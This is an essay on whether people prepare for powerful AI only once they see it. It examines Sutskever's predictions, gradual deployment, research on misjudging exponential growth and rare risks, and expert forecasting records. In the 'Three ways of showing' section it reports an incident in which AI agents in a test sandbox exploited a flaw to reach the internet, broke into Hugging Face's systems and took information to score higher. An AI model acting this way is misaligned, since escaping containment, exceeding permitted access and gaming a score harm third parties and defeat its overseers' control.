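# Why powerful AI is hard to imagine before it exists, and whether seeing it changes how people prepare

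## The claim that people prepare for powerful AI only once they see it

Several companies are openly trying to build AI systems more capable than any human. It is unclear whether anyone will prepare for such systems before they exist, and many people who work on AI are pessimistic. They think future systems will differ so much from present ones that hardly anyone can picture them, and that governments, the public and the developers themselves will therefore prepare seriously only after seeing a powerful system at work.

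Ilya Sutskever made this claim in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and then founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). He compared discussing future AI to discussing what it is like to be old and frail. A young person can talk about the condition and try to imagine it, but then returns to a present in which they are neither. Sutskever thought that most people who work on AI are in the same position, because the systems they expect to build are too unlike the ones they see every day. To address this, he said, "You've got to be showing the thing."

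The AI that people can see for now is the frontier model, one of the most capable general AI systems of its day. A frontier developer (a company that trains such models) starts with a very large neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. It trains the network on an enormous body of text and then on problems whose solutions the developer can grade. The trained model responds when someone writes to it. An AI agent is a model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes one action after another and looks at each result before choosing the next. Agents can work for hours without a person approving each step. That persistence lets them solve hard, open-ended problems, but as OpenAI noted in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it also gives them more opportunities to do things nobody wanted.

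Besides the distance between present and future systems, Sutskever gave a second reason why people fail to imagine powerful AI. He told Patel that AI does not feel powerful to the people who build it, because they keep running into its mistakes. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model agrees but introduces a second one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model agrees again and brings back the first. Experiences like this make it hard to believe that a later version of the same program could be dangerous.

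This is slightly at odds with a graduation speech Sutskever gave at the University of Toronto five months earlier. In the speech, excerpted in Shimabukuro (2025), he told students that simply using the best current AI gives a person an intuition of what is coming. But researchers at AI companies use the best current AI all day, and he later said that most of them can't imagine its successors. Both remarks can be true if what people learn depends on how close the system they see is to the system to come, but then the most instructive demonstrations would arrive last.

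### The predictions

Sutskever offered several of his remarks explicitly as predictions. In a form that someone could check, the main ones are:

1. Frontier developers that compete fiercely will cooperate on safety.
2. As AI becomes more visibly powerful, governments and the public will want to do something about it.
3. Once AI starts to feel powerful to the people who build it, all the AI companies will change their approach to safety and become "much more paranoid".

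Later in the interview he added a looser prediction, that the companies' strategies will converge. He said it will at some point become more or less clear to everyone that developers need to talk to each other, and that the first real superintelligence (a system well beyond human ability) should care about people or about sentient life in general.

Sutskever had already predicted this cooperation two years earlier in his TED talk *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*, where he described a "force" that gave him hope. He argued that as each generation of AI lets more people experience what the technology can do, they will see how much trepidation is appropriate, and rivals will start to collaborate out of self-interest. He expected competing companies to share technical information to make their AI safe, and thought that governments might do the same. In 2023 he cited as evidence the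 Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of the leading developers, and in 2025 he cited what he called a first small step between OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic.

These predictions are hard to disprove because none has a date and the third depends on AI feeling powerful. If developers stay relaxed, a defender of the theory can always reply that AI doesn't feel powerful yet. That reply could remain available for a long time, since Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. The predictions also differ in how much would have to change for them to come true. An opinion poll could show that the public wants something done. Cooperation could mean a joint press release or a shared limit on training, and only the limit would require anyone to give up much.

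So the useful test is whether people prepare, meaning that they take action that requires real sacrifice to meet a system or danger that does not yet exist. Such action includes laws, spending, safeguards, pauses and new institutions. Some of it had happened by late 2026, including a pause in training that OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, said had done real competitive harm. But an action that follows a demonstration was not necessarily caused by it.

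### The case for gradual deployment

Sutskever's remedy resembles OpenAI's older policy of gradual deployment, which means releasing successively stronger AI systems so that society can adapt to each before the next. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, argued for the policy in 2023 in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He used AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems "generally smarter than humans".

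Altman wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning in a vacuum is very difficult, and a developer does better to release a system, watch what happens and correct course. He also argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and harms for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are fairly low. He wanted to avoid a situation in which humanity has only one chance to get it right. But he said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, for example by helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race.

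There are two arguments here, one about engineering and one about communication. Patel made the engineering argument to Sutskever with the examples of aeroplanes and the Linux operating system, which became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever pressed the communication argument. He said that people find an essay about what AI will do interesting, but that the effect of seeing an AI do it is "incomparable". When Patel suggested that release helps to communicate the idea, Sutskever corrected him: "Communicate the AI, not the idea." The engineering argument could be right even if the communication argument fails, since a company can learn a great deal from its users' complaints without any government or voter changing course.

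In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump and had therefore treated weak systems with outsized caution. It had at first withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for fear of malicious use. OpenAI now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and said that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed this history (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he held that the staged release of GPT-2 had already followed the gradual approach and was a sensible response to what people knew at the time.

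In both accounts of the dispute, OpenAI took a precaution against misuse because it worried about what the model might enable. This is a small counterexample to the claim that people prepare for powerful AI only once they see it. It is small because the precaution was easy to take and the company soon released much stronger systems.

Gradual deployment also depends on each step being small enough for people to adapt to. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, complained that OpenAI had not made clear what it meant by "continuous" progress. The complaint seems fair, because a series of systems can improve without any jump in ability and still improve faster than a parliament can legislate. Altman had written in 2023 that even if the transition to much more powerful AI starts slowly, OpenAI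 expected it to go "pretty quickly in the final stages", when time to adapt would be most useful.

Sutskever became less committed to building superintelligence without releasing anything along the way. When he launched SSI in June 2024, he called it a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", as Quartz reported. The company would sell nothing before then, and the Associated Press, in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, quoted its promise to insulate safety work from short-term commercial pressures. By November 2025, when asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, he answered "maybe". He still saw the appeal of avoiding what he called the rat race, which forces every company in the market to make difficult trade-offs. But he now gave more weight to deploying AI incrementally and in advance,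 because he thought the world needs to see it.

He had believed since at least 2023 that seeing AI changes how people behave. He changed his mind about whether his own company, SSI, should do some of the showing, but said only that this "may" work its way into its plans. He also said that a straight shot would have ended in a gradual release anyway, so the two strategies were never complete opposites. A year later, SSI's plans had not visibly changed. In August 2026, Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that a first product might be near, but that October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* still quoted the "one goal and one product" line from the company's website.

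OpenAI's argument for showing AI to the world is also an argument for selling it, so the company's commercial interest deserves some weight. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman called the strategy of releasing early versions so that people can "form intuitions" one of the company's best decisions ever. Sutskever had less to gain when he made the argument, since it counted against the plan on which he had raised $3 billion. His view is therefore somewhat better evidence, but it was an intuition, with no study to support it.

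### Five links

The claim sounds like a single observation about human nature. It is closer to a chain:

1. Imagination fails. People, experts included, cannot form an adequate picture of powerful AI from descriptions and arguments.
2. A demonstration informs. Watching a real system gives observers a truer idea of what later systems will do.
3. Changed beliefs reach the agenda. The people who have been impressed include, or can move, those who decide what a company or a government attends to.
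4. The agenda yields action. Attention turns into preparation that costs somebody something.
5. The action is timely and fits the danger. It comes before the harm, and it addresses the harm that is actually coming.

People conclude from the chain that showing AI to the world is both necessary and sufficient for the world to prepare. That conclusion fails if any of the five links fails. If imagination works better than Sutskever thinks, showing AI is not necessary, and a good essay or forecast might be enough. If any of the other four links fails, showing AI is not sufficient. Suppose, for illustration, that each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The whole chain then has about a 33% chance of holding (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the conclusion can be unreliable even if every link is plausible.

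The claim that people prepare for powerful AI only once they see it is easy to confuse with the claim that they will prepare once they see it. A treaty that governments sign before any demonstration is evidence against the first claim, while a spectacular demonstration that leads to no preparation is evidence against the second. Sutskever's comparison to old age supports the first claim, but his predictions all concern the second.

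Sutskever's interview also contains a reason to doubt the second. When Patel remarked on how normal it felt that companies were investing about 1% of GDP in AI, Sutskever answered that "we get used to things pretty fast". He thought this was partly because investment figures are abstract, and he expected people to feel AI's effects strongly once it spread through the economy. But people may get used to capable machines just as quickly, especially when they are released gradually. Critics also worry that there may never be a moment that everyone recognises as the alarm. If so, a developer who promises to change course when the danger is plain can keep waiting for a final proof, as Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*.

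### Three ways of showing

"Showing the thing" can mean different kinds of events, and people learn different things from them. One kind is a capability demonstration, in which people see a real system do something they had not seen a machine do. The clearest example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when millions of people typed a question and got a fluent answer. Altman recalled in OpenAI's anniversary post that after GPT-4 followed, AGI "was no longer a crazy thing to consider". Because nothing has to go wrong in a capability demonstration, a person could come away delighted and with no thought of danger.

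A staged demonstration is a test or display built to show what a system can or might do. In capture-the-flag exercises, for example, security researchers have a model try to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The designers choose the target and can publish the score. They can show a dangerous ability before it harms anyone, but a sceptic can always object that the set-up was artificial.

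A warning shot is an event, usually harmful but short of catastrophe, that makes a larger future danger seem real. One such event began as a staged test. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a swarm of AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the outside world. Drawing on earlier press reports, the Hindustan Times article *AI 'doomsday' debate* recounted that the agents found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold material related to the test, so they broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher. Although OpenAI had arranged the test, nobody had arranged the attack on Hugging Face, so the sceptic's objection to staged tests is much weaker here.

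## Why people misjudge systems they have not yet seen

People may be unable to picture powerful AI because they reason poorly about it or because some of the facts don't exist yet. They misread growth rates and judge by whatever examples they happen to remember. But nobody has designed the future systems yet, so even someone who reasons well would lack some facts about them.

A better explanation or graph can correct an error of judgement before anyone builds the system, but it can't supply missing facts. To learn those, people may have to wait for the real system, or at least something close to it.

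### Growth that people underestimate

The best-documented error is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor per period. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people yearly figures of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and asked them to predict the figure five years after the last one. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is 22,026. Ninety percent of the participants guessed less than half of that.

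Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarised these guesses with a model. If the true yearly growth factor is e^b, people extrapolate as if it were αe^(βb), where β is the share of the exponent they take in and α is a correction that varies from person to person. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example above b is 1, so someone with β = 0.2 and no correction (α = 1) multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72 and predicts about 400. Wagenaar and Timmers also found that showing people more of the series does not help, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978).

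Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, raised a good objection to these experiments. Wagenaar's participants had to guess the rule behind each series, and no continuation is correct unless the rule is stated. But people make large errors even when they know the rule. Jones discussed an experiment by Keren, who told Canadian participants that an object now cost $3.00 and that prices would keep rising by 70% a year. The object would cost $2,971 after 13 years, but the median guess was $20.70. Jones thought that people were fitting a gentler curve, a quadratic, which would have given about $55.

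In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people on scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential growth. A logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth looks like a straight line, reduced the error, and so did knowledge of mathematics.

During the first COVID-19 lockdown, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities about an imaginary country with 974 infections. One randomly chosen group was told that infections grew by 26% a day and estimated how many there would be in 30 days. The answer is about a million, but 90% of the group guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. Another group was given the same growth rate as a doubling time of three days, and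 its median guess was 256,000. The remaining students were asked how long the country would take to reach a million infections, and their median answer was 30 days, which is correct. Knowing that people underestimate such growth did not keep students from underestimating it themselves.

People might judge AI progress better if they were asked when a system will reach a given ability, rather than how capable systems will be in five years. This is a guess based on a study of infections, but it would be easy to test.

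A correction can also change which policies people support. Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online studies with American participants in March 2020 (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). In the first, people underestimated the virus's growth over the previous days by 45.7% on average. In the second, some participants first read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates improved, and they supported social distancing more than the others did. In the third, people who worked out the future spread in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than people who made a single guess, and also gave more support to strict measures.

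Three sentences of text changed participants' opinions, which is evidence that people can change their minds without seeing something for themselves. The evidence is limited because the participants were already living through the pandemic, which Lammers and colleagues thought might have made them readier to learn, and because people can say they support a measure without giving anything up.

Jones's objection also applies to AI. Nobody knows what rule AI progress follows, so a person who expects it to slow down is not necessarily misunderstanding exponential growth.

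### Recall, distance and mood

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic in *Availability: A heuristic for judging frequency and probability* (1973). They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of an English word. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people thought most of them were more common as the first. It is much easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K as the third letter.

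People tend to judge future AI systems by the examples that come to mind most easily, which are present systems and films. Remembering a clumsy chatbot makes future AI seem tame, though remembering a film may make it seem alarming. This reliance on easily recalled examples, known as the availability heuristic, is a reason to expect people to misjudge AI they haven't seen, but they won't necessarily worry too little about it.

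The same heuristic may explain part of why people underestimate exponential growth. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, and students who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The early steps of the ascending version are small, and people's estimates stay near them. Timmers and Wagenaar used this idea to reduce exponential growth bias. They had students extrapolate falling series, and about a quarter of the students got the answers right. Many rising series can be restated this way. For example, as the price of petrol rises, the amount a dollar buys falls. A falling series such as the price of having AI do a fixed piece of work might convey progress better than a rising score.

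Psychological distance may be another reason. According to Trope and Liberman's construal level theory, people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. In *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal* (2002), Liberman, Sagristano and Trope had students imagine events such as a camping trip, either soon or months away, and sort 38 related objects into groups. Students who imagined the distant event made fewer, broader groups.

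Sorting camping gear is very different from neglecting a future danger, and the theory does not say that abstract thought always lowers concern. The evidence for the theory is also weaker than it once looked. In a reanalysis, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals That Evidence for and Size of Construal Level Theory Effects is Substantially Overestimated*, Maier and colleagues (2022) argued that journals had mostly published the favourable results. Distance is probably the least reliable of the explanations discussed here.

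The economist George Loewenstein studied a different failure, which he called the empathy gap. People in one emotional or bodily state are bad at predicting what they will want and do in another. In one experiment he later drew on, from Read and van Leeuwen's *Predicting Hunger* (1998), 200 office workers in Amsterdam chose a snack to receive a week later. Some knew they would be hungry when it arrived. Of these, 78% chose an unhealthy snack if they were also hungry when choosing, but only 56% did if they had recently eaten. Both groups were predicting what they would want when hungry, but the people who had eaten let their present comfort influence the prediction.

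This experiment comes closest to Sutskever's comparison with imagining old age. But it concerns people's knowledge of themselves, so it is more relevant to how people will react to an AI system than to what the system will be able to do. A developer who promises to stop when its systems become dangerous is predicting how its staff will act when they are alarmed or excited by commercial prospects, but they are in neither state when the promise is made. The same doubt applies to Sutskever's own prediction that developers will become much more paranoid.

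### Reading about a risk and living with it

Sutskever assumes that experience makes people take AI more seriously than descriptions do. The experiments suggest that experience often makes people take rare dangers less seriously. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* gives the example of vaccination. Parents who read about a vaccine's rare side effects may give them too much weight, while doctors who have vaccinated many children without trouble may give them too little.

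Psychologists study this gap with what *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* calls a computerised money machine. A participant sees two buttons without knowing what either pays, and each click produces a random payoff. In the simplest version, the participant can click as often as they like at no cost before making one choice that counts. The experimenters compare these choices with those of people who read the payoffs and probabilities instead.

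Hertwig and colleagues used this design with 100 students in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read a description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. Both groups were small, but students who learned by clicking also tended to neglect rare outcomes in the other problems.

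Part of the explanation is that the students saw few outcomes. They typically clicked only about 15 times across both buttons, and someone who tries a gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 10% (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). *Experience and rationality under risk* explains that the researchers also blamed people's tendency to give more weight to recent outcomes, which usually don't include the rare event.

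These explanations don't cover everything. Research cited in *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* found that people who learn from experience often overestimate how frequent a rare event is, yet still give it too little weight when they choose. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found that description and experience lead to different choices even when the outcomes are as common as heads and tails. People who learned from experience gambled more over gains than over losses, the reverse of the usual pattern for described gambles.

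People can give rare AI failures too little weight or too much, depending on whether they learn about them from experience or from descriptions. Suppose a system does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 conversations. A person who has had 500 conversations with it has a 95% chance of never having seen this happen. Gradual deployment could therefore lower concern about a real danger by giving people real but limited evidence of safety. But most people learn of accidents from the news, and they tend to give too much weight to rare events that are described to them. One widely reported failure could raise concern quickly, whether or not it was typical. The developer, which sees all the conversations, could help correct both errors by publishing how often such failures happen.

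### Experiences that nobody can assess beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some choices, a person cannot know beforehand how good an outcome would be for them, which is a stronger claim than any of these experiments support. Under standard decision theory, people should estimate the value of each outcome, weight it by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. But sometimes the value depends on what the experience is like, which only someone who has had it knows. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. Becoming a parent may also change what a person cares about, so it is unclear whether they should decide by their present preferences or by those they would have as a parent.

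One reply, which Pettigrew proposed in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015), is that people can treat how much they will value an outcome as one more unknown and assign probabilities to it. Someone deciding whether to have a child can use other parents' reports to estimate those probabilities. Paul worries that a person who decides this way is relying on statistics about strangers for one of the most personal choices of their life. That seems a real loss of authenticity, but a government planning for a new technology doesn't face that problem.

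Even if Paul is right about parenthood, her argument applies to only a small part of judging a technology. Whether an AI system can break into a power company's network depends on the system and the network, so an engineer can investigate it without knowing what it is like to live through a blackout. Paul allowed that people don't need to be eaten by a shark to know they should avoid it.

Paul's argument does fit some questions about AI, such as whether a person would find life good in a society where machines did nearly all the work. A demonstration would not settle that question, because watching a machine write a program for an hour is very different from living in such a society for ten years. So where her argument applies, it counts against Sutskever's remedy as well as the essays he finds inadequate.

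### Facts that are missing

Some causes of misjudgment lie in the systems themselves and would remain even if everybody reasoned perfectly. The most obvious is that nobody knows how these systems will be designed. Sutskever told Patel that progress between 2020 and 2025 had come mostly from scaling, or training with more data and computing power. He doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything, and thought researchers were back to trying one idea after another. If he is right, the people who plan to build superintelligence can't yet describe it.

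Current systems are also a confusing guide to later ones. Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. He compared a model to a student who wins programming contests after practising for 10,000 hours. That student will probably have a worse career than a naturally gifted classmate who practised for 100 hours. An observer can therefore infer less from a model's test score than from the same score by a person.

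Unseen systems are also hard to predict because more of the same ingredient can produce a new kind of behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued this in his essay series *More Is Different for AI* (2022). A little uranium does nothing remarkable, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear chain reaction. Steinhardt thought that neural networks behave similarly. One of his cases was GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the text a user gave it. Smaller models were much worse at picking up tasks this way.

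Steinhardt concluded that researchers who extrapolate from current systems will miss important changes, and that thought experiments deserve more weight than engineers usually give them. This counts against the claim that people must see AI to understand it. If scale brings new kinds of behaviour, today's system is a poor guide to the next one, and people who watch it closely may learn the wrong lesson.

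Researchers disagree about how sudden such changes are. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones improved sharply. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

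Schaeffer and colleagues argue that apparent jumps in a model's ability can come from the way it is scored. Suppose a ten-digit sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so steady improvement in the model looks like a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that required the right choice from a list. When they used scores that gave partial credit, several jumps became smooth curves.

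The jumps can still be harmful. A break-in that needs ten successful steps fails if the attacker completes only nine, so an all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters to the victim. But someone who measures success on each step might see the danger coming before any attack succeeds.

Later work partly supports both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's general error in predicting text fell below a threshold, even when performance was scored continuously. Zhao and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained similar small models from different random starting points, and some acquired an ability while others did not. Greater scale smoothly raised the chance of acquiring it,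 although any single model could appear to jump.

Scoring rules explain many of the reported jumps, but probably not all of them. The more useful dispute is now about prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had been sceptical of the jumps, found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to each wrong answer. Even when past scores form a smooth curve, it can still be hard to predict where the curve will go next.

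### A projection seven months ahead

People misjudge unseen systems partly because of how the mind works and partly because of the systems themselves. Data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, illustrate both causes. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to find each system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the system completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. The time horizon measures one kind of ability and can't reveal a new kind, but people can use it to make forecasts that can be checked.

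In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A forecast from these two values of what the best system will manage seven months after GPT-5 depends heavily on the assumed form of growth. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the last column shows the forecast with GPT-5's value reduced by the full 20%.

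| Assumption | Projection for March 2026 | With GPT-5 lowered by 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line through GPT-4 and GPT-5 | 4.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 7.1 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 12.0 hours | 9.6 hours |

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The estimate has a wide interval, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current test set has too few tasks that long. The measurement can't show exactly how far off each projection was, but the straight-line projection looks badly wrong.

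Drawing the straight line would have been the mistake that Wagenaar and Sagaria studied. But someone who instead assumed a seven-month doubling time, METR's main estimate for 2019 to 2025, would still have expected less than half of the measured value. The growth rate had probably changed, and no one can detect a change in the rate from two data points, so this second shortfall has little to do with intuition about exponents.

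The four-month row relies on hindsight. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for instance, did not publish its estimate of a 4.2-month doubling time until May 2026, and that estimate was for a stricter horizon, at which systems succeed 80% of the time. METR's January report had already given a faster rate, a doubling every 89 days since 2024, which would have given a projection of about 19 hours. So a careful reader in January could have forecast March's result fairly well without seeing the new model, but only by trusting the recent trend over the longer one.

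## How well experts foresaw what AI would do

In *Hazards of Prophecy*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) wrote that experts who misjudge the future of technology do so in one of two ways. In a failure of nerve, forecasters have all the relevant facts but cannot accept where they lead. Simon Newcomb, for instance, "proved" that flight was impossible when others had already worked out the basic facts of aeronautics. In a failure of imagination, forecasters reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for important facts that nobody has discovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of, but within fifty years of his death astronomers were finding out with the spectroscope. Clarke's other example of this failure was Ernest Rutherford, who mocked people who expected to harness atomic energy.

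Arthur C. Clarke distinguished failures of nerve, which are errors of judgement, from failures of imagination, which come from missing facts. Both lead people to expect too little, and he thought too much imagination was much rarer than too little. But he had collected confident claims that something was impossible, and such claims can only be wrong by expecting too little. Clarke himself expected too much when he said, in a talk around 1970, that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001.

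### Predictions that came true late or not at all

AI researchers have expected too much of their field since it began. In 1955, John McCarthy and three colleagues asked for money for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer, studying how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one such problem in that time. This was more modest than the promise to solve AI that people often remember, but machines that used language fluently were still more than sixty years away.

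Herbert Simon, who took part in the Dartmouth meeting, made bolder predictions. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until forty years later. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Driverless cars also arrived later than predicted. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he said that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither happened, but by the time Karnofsky reviewed the state of AI in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025), other companies' driverless taxis were carrying passengers. Musk also predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false.

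The most carefully graded overestimate is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all of an AI company's programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared the scenario's first year with what happened. For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as they had described.

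The 65% figure depends on how the group weighted the predictions. A simple average of all 15 gave 75%, but seven were about computing power, so the group averaged within each category first. Either way, the error was modest. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

### Test scores that came early

Experts have mostly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems. The MATH benchmark, published in 2021, consists of competition mathematics problems. Its creators thought AI would need new breakthroughs to match people on it. That year Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley researcher, commissioned forecasts of the best score in June 2022. The best system at the time solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, but the actual score was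 50%. According to Karnofsky, this was far outside even their most aggressive predictions, and it took only minor changes to how developers trained and set up their systems.

A larger group did little better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in AI or in other fields with catastrophic risks. Others were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what later happened:

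| Benchmark or event | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An outcome with a 9% chance will sometimes happen. The four outcomes in the table also aren't independent, because one unexpectedly good generation of models could produce all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. But the forecasters' underestimates were specific to AI. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

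More elaborate methods can fail in the same way. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train an AI that transforms the economy. According to Scott Alexander's review of her work, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing, but assumed that training methods became 30% more efficient each year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow about fourfold at her rate and 243-fold at the higher one. She had said she was least sure of this input, but the error in it was enough to make the whole estimate wrong by years.

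The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test built from contest questions. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the test, reports that the best model available when it was published solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

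The experts' forecasts were too low, but by less than the percentages suggest. The apparent jump of five years' expected progress in a few weeks comes from a set of only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a forecast of 14% amounts to about two. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and together had solved three different ones, so AI as a whole had gained only two. The test uses new problems each quarter, and FRI warned that later scores could be lower.

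### Why the errors differ

The same person can expect too little of AI systems and too much of their effects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that AI would first beat people in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. It did so in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which did not happen. A win at Diplomacy depends almost entirely on the AI system, whereas a rise in propaganda also requires people who want to spread it and an audience that believes it.

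Most benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to grade, and these are the kinds of tasks developers can train a system to do better. Jobs involve vague instructions and rare situations, and a company may have to reorganise before it gains anything from a capable model. A car that handles 99% of situations would do very well on a driving test, but nobody could safely sleep while it drove. Forecasters therefore seem likely to underpredict benchmark scores and overpredict effects on work and the economy.

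A survey of people who expected fast progress only partly fits this. At the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly followers of the newsletter AI Digest, predicted where AI would stand a year later. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives these results:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
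| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
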